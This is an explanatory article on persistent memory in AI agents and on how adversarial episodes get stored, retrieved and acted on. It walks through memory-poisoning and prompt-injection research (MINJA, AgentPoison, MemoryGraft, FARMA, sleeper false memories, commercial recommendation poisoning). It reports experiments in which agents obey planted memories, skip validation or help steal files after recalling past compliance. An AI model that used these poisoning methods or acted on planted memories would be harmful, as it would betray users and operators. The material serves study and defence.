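# Should AI agents with persistent memory carry adversarial episodes forward or forget them?

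## What is an adversarial episode, and which parts of it can an agent remember?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to produce text and to take actions such as looking up orders, sending email, editing files or issuing refunds. A language model on its own keeps nothing between conversations, so by default an agent starts every session blank. Developers increasingly give agents persistent memory, which is information that an agent stores in one session and can read in later ones. Some people try to manipulate the agents they deal with. An interaction of this kind is an adversarial episode, even if the agent doesn't notice the manipulation or the attempt fails. Traces of these episodes end up in the same memory as everything else the agent stores.

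Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent for the delivery address on an order that belongs to someone else's account. When the agent declines, she says the account is her sister's and the parcel is a birthday present. In her third message, she says she works for the shop's fraud team. In her fourth, she says a supervisor has already approved the request by phone and the delay is going to get somebody fired. The agent declines each time, closes the conversation and writes itself a note about what happened. The next morning, it still has the note when it starts a session with a new customer.

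Researchers have begun to test agents on similar cases. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) defines the attack as a multi-turn conversation in which an outsider who knows a few facts about the user tries to get the agent to make tool calls that lose money or leak sensitive information. The outsider can only send messages and cannot change the agent's instructions or tool outputs, so any harm follows from the agent's own decisions under pressure.

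Much weaker attacks have worked on deployed agents. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how hackers took over Instagram accounts by using a VPN to appear to be in the owner's region, then asking Meta's support assistant to change the account's email address. If the assistant had been keeping notes, it would presumably have recorded each conversation as a solved account problem.

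### How an agent's memory works

In most current systems, memory is text stored outside the model, and the model itself does not change. Software later puts some of that text back into the model's context, which is the input the model uses to produce its next output.

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) sorts this material into four types with names from psychology. Working memory is the live context. Episodic memory holds records of particular events, such as one conversation turn or one tool call. Semantic memory holds general knowledge without the event the agent learned it from, and procedural memory holds reusable skills and plans. In the survey's example of a returns desk, each return request leaves an episodic record. After hundreds of requests, the agent may condense these records into a semantic rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify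 for express replacement. A stored script for processing returns would be procedural memory.

Products and research systems store these things in several forms. The simplest is the raw transcript. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on four designs, including a version of this, a sliding window that carries past conversation forward.

Another form of memory is the note an agent writes for itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory of files that Claude can create, edit and delete, and an automatic instruction to check the directory before doing anything else. In its example, Claude is asked about a support ticket, finds files of customer service guidelines and refund policies, and reads the guidelines before offering to help write a response. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes such notes from instruction files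 that people write. The model reads both as text once they are in its context, but only the notes are easy for a stranger's words to get into.

Summaries involve less deliberate choice. ChatGPT's original memory feature, from April 2024, mostly saved things when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process that synthesises a picture of the user from many past chats. This process has since developed alongside the original feature and now replaces much of it. It picks up context that came up naturally in conversation, without anyone asking for it to be kept.

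Agents can also store task experiences, which record the job, the steps taken and the outcome, for reuse on similar jobs. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) presents a system that stores an episode after every task and, after every *N* episodes, condenses the stored episodes into procedures.

With a large store, the agent needs a way to find the right item. The usual method is vector search. Software converts each memory into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and it does the same with the current request. The cosine of the angle between the two measures how close they are. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* adds a second term for how much a memory *m* matters, given a request *q*:

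$$\text{score}(m,q)=\text{rel}(m,q)+\text{imp}(m)$$

Here rel is cosine similarity and imp is importance. A procedure's importance is its past success rate, and an episode's is the score the task received. The system standardises both terms and places the top *k* items in the context. It looks for a relevant procedure first and uses episodes if it finds none.

An honest customer of the shop who has forgotten where she sent her sister's present will phrase her request much as the next manipulator will, so similarity search will retrieve the note for both of them. Whether the note ranks high also depends on what the developers count as success, since a correct refusal may look like an unfinished task.

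Memory therefore runs in a cycle. The agent writes a record, retrieves it when a later request resembles it, and takes it into account when acting. It then updates the record, for example by merging ten similar notes into one rule, and may eventually forget it by deleting it or letting it expire. Research has covered this cycle unevenly. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded 435 works by the stages they address. It counted 269 for retrieval and 200 for writing, but 66 for forgetting and 27 for rollback, which means undoing decisions that a bad record caused. Only 87 dealt with any check between writing a record and trusting it.

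Updating memories can do damage even when nobody is attacking. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents often benefit from individual past episodes but do not reliably turn them into stable lessons. When agents working through a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles could choose to keep, delete or condense their records, they kept the raw episodes by default and did better than agents that had to condense. That default is harder to recommend for adversarial episodes than for ordinary experience, because their raw records contain the attacker's own words.

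### Five records of one episode

The conversation about the sister's parcel can leave at least five different records behind.

| Record | What it would hold in the support case | Where it usually sits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile text | The customer's four messages, word for word | Transcript or searchable database |
| Outcome | Request for another customer's address; agent refused | Stored task experience |
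| Tactic record | People may claim inside authority and urgency to get past an identity check | Note, rule or procedure |
| Judgement about the person | This account holder tried to obtain someone else's data | Customer profile |
| Audit log | Session, time, and what the agent read, wrote and did | Separate log outside the agent's context |

An agent that writes a note without guidance will tend to combine several of these. "Account 4417 pretended to be fraud team to get an address, refused, be careful" contains an outcome, a tactic and a verdict on a person. They are worth separating because they can have different effects. A tactic record can warn about false claims of authority without repeating any of the attacker's words. An outcome record can influence an agent even though it contains nothing hostile. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) changed only whether stored memories recorded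 success or failure, and this shifted how often agents went along with a later attack.

Unlike the rest, the audit log is read mainly by people. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory in the company's managed service creates a version that nobody can alter, and the service keeps versions for 30 days even if the agent or a developer deletes the memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that developers can see which agent and session a memory came from.

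Deleting one of the five records does not remove the others. OpenAI says in its ChatGPT help pages that a separate saved memory may remain after a user deletes the chat it came from. Ding and colleagues describe a general process in which agents condense episodes into facts and preferences and turn successful episodes into skills. If a shop deletes the four messages, its agent may still apply a rule it drew from them.

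### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and what memory adds

The customer in the example was attempting a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model do something its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. Her attempt was mild and used no technical trick.

In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads for its job, such as a web page, an email or an attached invoice, and the agent follows them. The user usually doesn't know the instructions exist. The attack is possible because the user's requests and outside content reach the model as text in one context, and the model can mistake data for instructions. Piet and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem, a security term for when a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

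In an agent without memory, the attacker's text disappears when the session ends, even if the damage remains. An agent with memory, as *MemHarmBench* (2026) explains, may save an instruction from outside as a rule or a preference and apply it in a later session, after the page or email that contained it is gone. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warned developers about this risk, noting that agents can write to their memory stores by default and that later sessions "read that content as trusted memory".

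Memory also allows an attack to take effect long after it is planted. In the simulated email assistant that Piet and colleagues built, the agent stores the planted text when the user asks it to read the inbox, and nothing visible happens. The text takes effect when the user later brings up a sensitive subject such as tax or health, and it still worked after 100 ordinary sessions. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a check that looks at one turn cannot observe both the planting and the harm. The agent has done nothing harmful yet when it stores the text, and the user's message may be innocent when the harm occurs.

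Stored content can also spread, because an agent summarises its notes, draws lessons from the summaries and may share a store with other agents. Lin and colleagues point out that when an agent distils a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson can gain retrieval priority and look more authoritative than the entry did. They also warn that slightly biased memories can slowly accumulate and together change an agent's behaviour well before any single one would set off a safety filter. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) add that, depending on what it is allowed to do, the same text can be harmless in passing, unsafe as a lasting memory and a critical risk once it has become a workflow rule.

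### Recognised and unrecognised attacks

Because the support agent knew that something was wrong, it can choose to keep the messages or discard them, record the tactic without the text, attach a warning, or pass the whole matter to a person. A policy of remembering or forgetting attacks makes sense for episodes like this one.

An agent can't choose whether to remember or forget an attack that nobody noticed, since it may believe the record of the attack is just a billing preference. The user in the *Trojan Hippo* experiments sees nothing unusual when the agent stores the planted text, and Meta's assistant handled the hackers' requests as ordinary ones. The only protection in these cases is rules that apply to every record, suspicious or not. One is to record each memory's provenance, meaning where it came from and who or what wrote it, so that the system can give less weight to anything that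 began as a stranger's email. Another is to have records expire.

General rules affect good memories as well as bad ones, and the good ones can be valuable. Anthropic's announcement of its managed memory quotes the online retailer Rakuten as saying its agents made 97% fewer first-pass errors with it, though this is a customer testimonial and the figure may be overstated. The rules can also leave bad memories in place. Anthropic sensibly advises developers to delete memory files that have gone unread for a long time, but Lin and colleagues note that keeping whatever agents use often or used recently may preserve hostile entries while legitimate ones lapse. An attacker who wants a memory to last will write one that matches common requests.

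A single conversation can contain both kinds of attack. Suppose the support agent's summary reads "fraud team employee asked for an address, declined". The agent refused the request but believed the person's false claim to be on the fraud team. Lin and colleagues report something similar in a test called PASB, in which a user makes a claim in one session and researchers then question the agent in a fresh one. The claim sometimes appeared in the stored notes with more confidence than the user had expressed, and the agents relied on it less after researchers edited the notes. So a refusal in the transcript is weak evidence that the agent recognised everything the person was trying to do.

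An attack may also go unrecognised until weeks later, when a customer complains and someone investigates. The investigator can clean up much more if the system recorded provenance from the start, because it is hard to work out afterwards which rules came from which conversation.

### Who reads the record

The record of an adversarial episode could have different readers. One possible reader is the acting agent, which has access to the order database and is serving a customer. When it retrieves the four hostile messages, they enter the same context as its instructions, where they could in principle succeed even though they failed the first time.

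Another possible reader is a guard, a component separate from the acting agent that decides whether a request or a memory may pass. The guard could compare a new message with past attacks and return only yes or no, so the agent never sees the old text. If the guard is a language model, hostile text might fool it too, but the shop doesn't have to give it any way to look up an address.

The remaining reader, a human operator, can study the attacker's exact words without much risk of obeying them, but only if the memory store lets people see its contents. Anthropic lets developers inspect and correct individual memories, and OpenAI shows ChatGPT users a summary they can edit. Piet and colleagues observe that vector stores, by contrast, typically give users no way to see their contents.

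Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store a document from permission to let it influence a decision. A system may store a document without treating it as an instruction or letting it authorise a tool call. In their formal model of an agent that learns, the system can commit a proposed change to memory, revise it, ignore it or quarantine it. The shop could quarantine the four messages, for instance, by keeping them where the acting agent cannot retrieve them until someone has reviewed them.

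People tend to approach those decisions with one of two intuitions. One is that the agent should carry the episode forward, because if it forgets the woman with the sister's parcel, it will be as naive when it meets her tomorrow as it was today. The other is that the agent should forget the episode, because she wrote part of whatever it remembers about her, and rereading that memory would give her a second chance to influence it.

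## How does hostile content enter memory and steer later sessions?

Three things have to happen before a stranger's words in one session can do harm in another. The agent writes them to memory, the system retrieves them in a later session, and the agent acts on what it reads. The attack fails if any step fails, so its overall chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{written})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{written})\times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

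The vertical bar means "given that". If an agent stores hostile text 90% of the time, retrieves the stored text half the time, and obeys the retrieved text a third of the time, the attack works about 15% of the time. Researchers use "attack success rate" for different parts of this product, so two papers that both report 90% may have measured different things.

Nearly all of this research concerns attacks that the agent doesn't recognise. The agent stores the planted text because it looks like an ordinary fact, preference or past success. The results are therefore good evidence about unnoticed attacks but much weaker evidence about a note that records a refusal, like the one in the parcel example.

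### Why the planted text has to look ordinary

In vector search, a record's score is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the current request, *q*, and that of the record's key, *k*, which is the part of the record that the system matches against:

$$\cos(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

The similarity score is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Since only the top few records reach the model, an attacker's record has to score higher than the legitimate ones.

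The attacker doesn't know exactly what the user will ask but can guess the subject. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked simulated office assistants through emails and calendar invitations. Their attacker sorts a public collection of business emails into topics and picks the topic *T* closest to the request they hope to exploit. They then score a draft message *p* by its average similarity to that topic, using an embedding model *E*:

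$$\text{score}(p,T)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q_i\in T}\cos\big(E(p),E(q_i)\big)$$

The attacker rewrites the draft until the score passes a threshold. The attack still worked when the researchers gave the attacker a different embedding model from the one the assistants used. Across five agent designs and four language models, the assistants stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time on average.

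Besides scoring high, hostile text has to get past filters and be believable to the agent. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted record that tells a hospital agent to skip its validation step. A simple filter would catch the word "skip". Even without a filter, the agent might ignore the record because it doesn't read like the agent's other entries.

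A record that resembles everyday requests can, to some extent, both score well in retrieval and avoid suspicion. The harmful part is difficult to fit in, because every unusual phrase that carries the attacker's purpose makes the record easier to notice and may also move its embedding away from the requests it needs to match.

How often planted text resurfaces also depends on the memory system. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one malicious instruction in the result of a single tool call and followed it through later tasks in five open-source memory systems. Four of the five stored some version of the text almost every time. A-MEM, which searches notes on whole sessions, retrieved it in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti, which keeps full episodes but returns short facts about how things are related, retrieved it in 33%. In one banking run the researchers inspected,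 Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word but returned facts that omitted it.

### Four write channels and six kinds of attack

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort the ways into memory by what triggers the write and what decides its content. They call these write channels, and there are four:

- Explicit instruction: the agent reads text that tells it to remember something and stores what the text dictates.
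- System prompt: the developer has told the agent to save anything relevant or useful, and the model judges each new piece of content against that policy.
- Compaction: the context fills up or the session ends, and the agent condenses the history into a summary for its memory.
- Experience to procedure: the agent finishes a task and turns the steps it took into a reusable skill.

An attacker who uses an explicit instruction controls the wording of the memory. In the other channels the model selects what to keep, so the attacker has to make the hostile content look worth keeping. The attacker in this study is an outsider who can only plant text in the web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs that the agent reads for its job. They cannot talk to the agent, see its memory or find out which model it runs on.

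Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark based on six classes of attack. Its 3,240 test cases cover seven kinds of work, including file handling, email, calendars and web browsing. In each case, the agent does a task that involves hostile material. A judge model then searches the agent's memory for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, a user asks about something related, and the judge checks whether the response reflects the instruction.

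The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with their default memory settings and the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "followed" is the share of successfully written memories that influenced the later session.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | OpenClaw: written / followed | Hermes: written / followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit command insertion | Tells the agent to remember something | 18% / 44% | 43% / 86% |
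| Conditional command insertion | Makes the write depend on a common reply from the user, such as agreeing | 68% / 14% | 76% / 93% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Repeats a claim so that it seems important enough for the summary | 45% / 11% | 85% / 70% |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | States a false fact that looks worth saving | 8% / 6% | 65% / 42% |
| False precedent insertion | Supplies a made-up record of a past success | 32% / 12% | 73% / 35% |
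| Skill-procedure insertion | Gets a harmful step into a task that the agent saves as a skill | Not applicable | 58% / 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging over the classes gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

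Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve memories more freely are easier to poison. This is plausible, but two agents and one model are weak evidence for a general rule. The rates could be too low, because in the email, Slack and web cases the researchers labelled the hostile text as untrusted, which a real attacker would not do. They could also be too high, because the researchers always chose a follow-up question related to the planted memory.

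Some of these attacks, such as fact injection, are hard to catch. In the researchers' example, a network guide says that staff normally re-enter their passwords on a certain help-desk site. The sentence contains no command and looks like the rest of the guide. Existing prompt-injection detectors caught fewer than half of the attacks that, like this one, had no visible sign of injection.

Using a harmful skill can also entrench it. Hermes revises its skills after using them and treats any step that ran without an error as sound, so later revisions may build on the attacker's step.

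### What attackers plant

Early attacks assumed the attacker had a lot of access. In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker must write malicious records directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base and get a trigger phrase into someone's later request. An optimisation procedure chooses the phrase so that requests containing it land in a small, distinctive region of the embedding space, where the malicious records are the closest matches.

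Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user could poison an agent's memory with neither. Their attack, MINJA, targets an agent that saves each request with its own reasoning and uses these records as examples for later requests. MINJA gets the agent to write the harmful records itself.

Suppose an attacker wants the agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a few sentences claiming that A's records are now stored under B. The agent uses this claim in its reasoning and saves both the question and the reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the added text each time until it is gone. The agent keeps reaching the same conclusion because it retrieves its own earlier records as examples. The memory now contains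 a question about A with nothing suspicious in it, paired with reasoning that leads to B. Such a record closely matches honest requests.

On average, the agents produced the intended records for 98.2% of the attack queries. When the researchers later asked ordinary questions about the victim, 76.8% of the answers followed the false reasoning, ranging from 57% on one hospital database to 99% for a shopping agent. Most of the tests used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

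MINJA also assumes that all users share one memory. The online shop would be exposed if its support agent kept past cases from all customers in one memory. If each customer had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account.

Attackers can also plant false records of past success. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested this on a data-analysis agent that runs code it finds in documentation. The agent reads what looks like a project's help file, and the code in it builds a memory store with 100 sound records and 10 harmful ones. The harmful records present bad practice as a proven method, such as filling in missing data with zeros and marking the job as successful. Across 12 ordinary requests that followed, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved were harmful (47.9%).

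The harmful records were retrieved so often partly because their wording resembled common requests. The agent also combined keyword and embedding searches, so a record only had to rank high in one of them. The test was small, used requests the researchers wrote themselves, and measured only retrieval. Srivastava and He say that the agent then adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often.

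FARMA, an attack developed by Karamchandani and colleagues, forges the agent's record of its own reasoning. The attacker plants three entries, written in the style of the hospital agent's own decision log, which state that an upstream system has already validated this source of data. The attacker then adds ten more entries that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The agent is never told to skip validation, but it imports new data unchecked because its memory records the validation as already done.

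Karamchandani and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with an empty memory and unsafely with the forged one. FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials with the hospital agent on each of three models, but in only 52% of trials with a question-answering agent and 48% with a shopping agent. The researchers attribute the difference to the other evidence these two agents could see, such as search results or product listings, while nothing in the hospital agent's prompt contradicted its memory. A defence that looks for records that disagree with the majority did not help the hospital agent, because the forged entries had become the majority. In FARMA the attacker needs write access to the memory store, perhaps through a compromised plugin, which is more access than MINJA requires.

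*MemIncept* spreads the attack over several requests that each look harmless, so a reviewer who checks memories one at a time could approve all of them. One part of its evolutionary search looks for a set of requests that together push the agent towards the attacker's goal, and the other keeps each request close to what ordinary users ask, so that the agent will retrieve it. The attack reportedly succeeds about as often as openly malicious records do and is hard for automated filters and human reviewers to detect.

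Karamchandani and colleagues point out that these attacks shouldn't be ranked by success rate, because they differ in what the attacker can do and in what counts as success. But in the finished MINJA, MemoryGraft and FARMA records, the harm comes from a believable account of what worked before, and the records may contain no hostile command. If the shop deleted every message that looked like an attack, it would probably still keep records like these.

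### One false memory, from document to action

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest measurement of all three steps. It studies "sleeper memory poisoning," in which a document or web page causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The memory has no effect until a conversation makes it relevant. For example, the assistant might store that the user prefers a certain brand of drink or always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address.

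The researchers wanted attack text that an attacker could reuse with any false memory and in any document. One language model generated templates, another analyzed why some failed, and the first then generated new ones. The researchers chose the final template by testing the best candidates on assistants that had not been used in the search. Separately, a program reworded each false memory to bring it closer to likely user requests.

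To test memory writing, they paired documents with false memories in 700 combinations. The documents came from 15 sources and included news articles, legal filings, patents and code. In 500 combinations the false memory concerned how the assistant talks or what it believes, and in the other 200 it concerned actions such as using tools. In one setup the model saved memories itself, as ChatGPT does, while in the other a separate memory manager monitored the conversation and selected what to save.

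The researchers put 400 of the false memories into the store themselves, alongside harmless ones, so that they could test retrieval and action even on a model that rarely wrote the false memory. Each test took place in a new session without the original document, and half of the sessions included a request related to the false memory. For memories about actions, the agent worked in a simulated OpenClaw environment.

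The table gives results for six models available in spring 2026. The writing figures come from the setup in which the model saved its own memories, and the last three columns cover false memories about actions. "Followed" means the agent acted on the memory once it was in the context.

| Model | Written: behaviour | Written: actions | Retrieved: related request | Followed: related request | Followed: unrelated request |
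| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 11% |

The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* reports that agents took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of evaluations, and describes this as a share of successful injections. The figure actually covers only related requests for which the false memory was also retrieved. Counting all successful injections would change the rate little for related requests, because the memory manager retrieved the false memory at least 94% of the time. For unrelated requests, it did so only 13–18% of the time.

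Pulipaka and colleagues also combined the three steps into an overall success rate. For related requests, the attack succeeded in 41–74% of conversations and 3–66% of agent tasks, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, it succeeded in at most 1% of conversations and 5% of agent tasks.

The models differed most in how readily they stored false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of those about actions and often explicitly refused, whereas other models tended not to mention failed attempts. Some of the variation comes from the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini. Adding a separate memory manager also cut its storage rate from 99.8% to 75% for false memories about behaviour and from 91.5% to 46.5% for those about actions.

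A model that rarely stores false memories may still act on those already in its memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never stored a false memory about actions, but when Pulipaka and colleagues put one into its context alongside a related request, the model acted on the memory 60% of the time. They suggest that these memories look like useful background, such as a preference or a requirement of the task. The agent can then follow the false memory and still seem to be doing what the user asked.

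The researchers also looked inside several open models to see why some attempts succeed. They measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. In each vulnerable model, the attack text received more attention in successful attempts than in failed ones. Attention can't fully explain the successes, though, because GPT-OSS-20B gave some attention to the attack text but stored none of the false memories in a small test. For an attack to succeed, the model apparently also has to treat the text as an instruction to carry out.

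### How the risk builds up over many sessions

A stored record gets another chance to do harm every time a session might retrieve it. Suppose the agent writes the record with probability *w*, and each later session retrieves and acts on it with probability *p*. The chance of at least one harmful act in *n* sessions is

$$P(\text{at least one harmful act})=w\,\big(1-(1-p)^n\big)$$

where $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that every session passes without harm. If *w* is 0.95, *p* is 0.10 and *n* is 20, the result is 0.95 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 0.83. So a record that does nothing in nine sessions out of ten will probably still do harm within 20.

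The calculation assumes that *p* is the same for every agent and every session, and that sessions are independent. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If one agent in ten instead followed its planted record in every session and the other nine never did, the average rate per session would still be 0.10, but the chance of any harm in 20 sessions would fall to 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095.

Real systems can be closer to the second case than the first. Yang and colleagues found that an agent using a memory system called Letta carried out the attacker's goal in 15.3% of later tasks, and at least once in 16.7% of runs. Each run had at least two later tasks, so at least 28% of runs should have gone wrong if every task had carried the same independent risk. Instead, the harm was concentrated in a small number of runs that went wrong repeatedly. This may be because Letta supplies its core memory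 to every session, so anything that gets in there keeps coming back.

The risk per session can also fall over time. In longer runs of up to 60 sessions, the attack had a weaker effect on four of the memory systems after 30 sessions than in the first ten, but its effect on Letta stayed at around 15%. Legitimate memories can weaken an attack further by competing with hostile ones for retrieval.

An agent that follows a planted instruction may also save a record of having done so, and later sessions can retrieve that record along with the original. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. When they had a language model tune the attack text to each memory system, the share of Letta's poisoned retrievals that contained both the original and a later copy rose from 21% to 53%. Several agreeing records can make the attacker's instruction look like established practice.

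Tuning the planted text for memory can make the attack less visible at first. With a system called Mem0, the share of agents that immediately obeyed the text fell from 21% to 10%, while the share of later tasks it affected rose from 8% to 21%. An operator who watched only the session in which the text arrived would have thought the attack was getting weaker.

### Attacks on products in use

Security researchers have shown that memory poisoning works on real products as well as in simulations. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research group Unit 42, demonstrates an attack on the memory feature of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents that keep information between conversations. A prompt injection could alter an agent's memory so that the agent kept behaving maliciously.

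ChatGPT has had a similar weakness. Karamchandani and colleagues describe the SpAIware disclosure, in which researchers used indirect prompt injection to write entries into ChatGPT's persistent memory. OpenAI took more than two months to fix the flaw.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The researchers picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that those attacks carry over to real products but not how often a new attack would work. The tests also covered only whether the assistants stored the memory, not whether it affected later sessions.

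Researchers carried out all these attacks to study the products, but Microsoft (2026) reports that companies are doing something similar for profit, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary, but it also contains a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that tools for making them are freely available.

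Microsoft's figures cover attempts, but not how many assistants saved the instruction or how many people later got a biased recommendation. Some attempts may well have worked, since commercial manipulation was among the easiest kinds of false memory to plant in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments. A customer who asks for a product recommendation weeks later would have little reason to connect the answer with a button on a website.

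## What does an agent learn from its own record of having refused or given in?

MemoryGraft relies on false records of past success, but an agent that gives in to an attacker will write such a record itself. Suppose the shop's support agent had believed the story about the fraud team and handed over the address. It would probably have stored the conversation as a solved case, and the record could accurately describe what the agent did. The agent would then have a precedent for complying the next time someone claimed to be from the fraud team.

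### A record of refusing and a record of complying

Han put records like these into agents' memories and measured what the agents did next. The attacker is another AI agent, which sends its target a task over the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), a standard that lets agents give each other work. The attacker asks the target to install a new tool and then use it. The tool lets the attacker run commands on the target's machine and steal a decoy file.

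Han wrote two records that differ only in their endings. Both begin by saying that a remote agent asked the target agent to call a particular tool and return the results. In one, the target refused and didn't call the tool. In the other, it called the tool, the command finished without an error, and the target returned the results. Neither record contains an instruction. Han placed one or both records in memory, in either order, then cleared the session and sent the attack.

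The experiment used two agent programs, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenClaw, both running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also varied the label on the attacker's message. A strong label marked the message as untrusted content from a remote agent and warned against following instructions in it. A weak label stated only that the message arrived over A2A. In one setup, the attacker added a forged line claiming that the message came directly from the user.

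Each of the four setups had 20 trials in each of the four memory conditions, 320 in total. For comparison, Han reused 80 no-memory trials from a larger experiment on labels. The table gives the share of trials in which the model failed to refuse, even if the agent's software later blocked the attack.

| Setup | No memory | Refused before | Complied before | Both, complied first | Both, refused first |
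| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, strong label | 10% | 0% | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| Claude Code, strong label, forged line | 85% | 5% | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| OpenClaw, weak label | 55% | 20% | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| OpenClaw, strong label | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| All four | 40.0% | 6.2% | 81.2% | 41.2% | 43.8% |

The attacker stole the file in 67.5% of trials when the agent remembered complying, and in none when it remembered refusing.

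With both records in memory, agents failed to refuse about as often overall as they did with no memory, and the order of the records made no clear difference. This could mean that the records cancelled out or that agents followed one of them at random, which would have given a rate of about 44%, the same as Han found. Results from the individual setups suggest that the records did cancel out in three cases. In Claude Code with a strong label, for example, following a record at random would give 40%, but the agent failed to refuse in only 5% or 10% of trials, much as it did without memory.

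The exception was OpenClaw with a weak label, which failed to refuse in 55% of trials without memory and in 80% and 90% with the two records. An agent with little other reason for suspicion may give more weight to the record of complying. The increase could also be chance, since Han calculates that a comparison between groups of 20 can reliably detect only differences of about 43 percentage points or more.

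A record of complying also undid much of the protection from the strong label. With neither memory nor a forged line, each program failed to refuse a strongly labelled message in 10% of trials. With the record, Claude Code failed in 80% and OpenClaw in 50%. Han suspects that the model gives its own memory more weight than a label on the message, though the experiment didn't measure this.

Han also concludes that memory has a larger effect than any label. This is true if we compare the two records with each other, because their failure rates are 75 points apart, while a strong label lowered the rate by 56 to 61 points compared with no label in the larger experiment. But compared with no memory, a record of refusing lowered the rate by only 34 points and a record of complying raised it by 41. A developer choosing between a strong label and a record of refusals would probably do better with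 the label.

The developer could also label the memory as untrusted. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026), Hermes refused the attack in all 20 trials. After Han gave it a memory of a successful attack, the attacker achieved its full goal in 35% of trials. Adding the label brought refusals back to 100%. An agent that distrusts everything it remembers would presumably benefit less from its good memories, but Han didn't measure that effect.

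The main result is probably too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one author, one model and one type of attack. Han also picked the four setups partly for their rates without memory. Rates of 10% or 85% in a small sample tend to move towards the middle on a repeat test, which could exaggerate some of the changes.

More importantly, the record described almost exactly the request that followed, including the tool's name. The experiment therefore shows that remembering a refusal helps an agent refuse the same request again, but it doesn't show that the memory helps against a new trick. The support agent might remember refusing someone who posed as a fraud officer and still believe someone posing as a courier.

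We also don't know whether the record of refusing made the agents turn down harmless requests, because Han tested harmless tasks with the labels but not with the memories. The results with labels give some reason to worry. Claude Code running a different model, GLM-5.3, completed all 20 requests to register a harmless calculator when the messages had no label, but refused all 20 when they had a strong label.

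### Why agents follow precedent

The likely explanation is imitation. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their context, and many agents use memory to supply those examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three agents that use memory this way. One answers questions about health records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on networks. Each agent stores its past tasks along with what it did, and when it gets a new task, it retrieves the records of the most similar ones.

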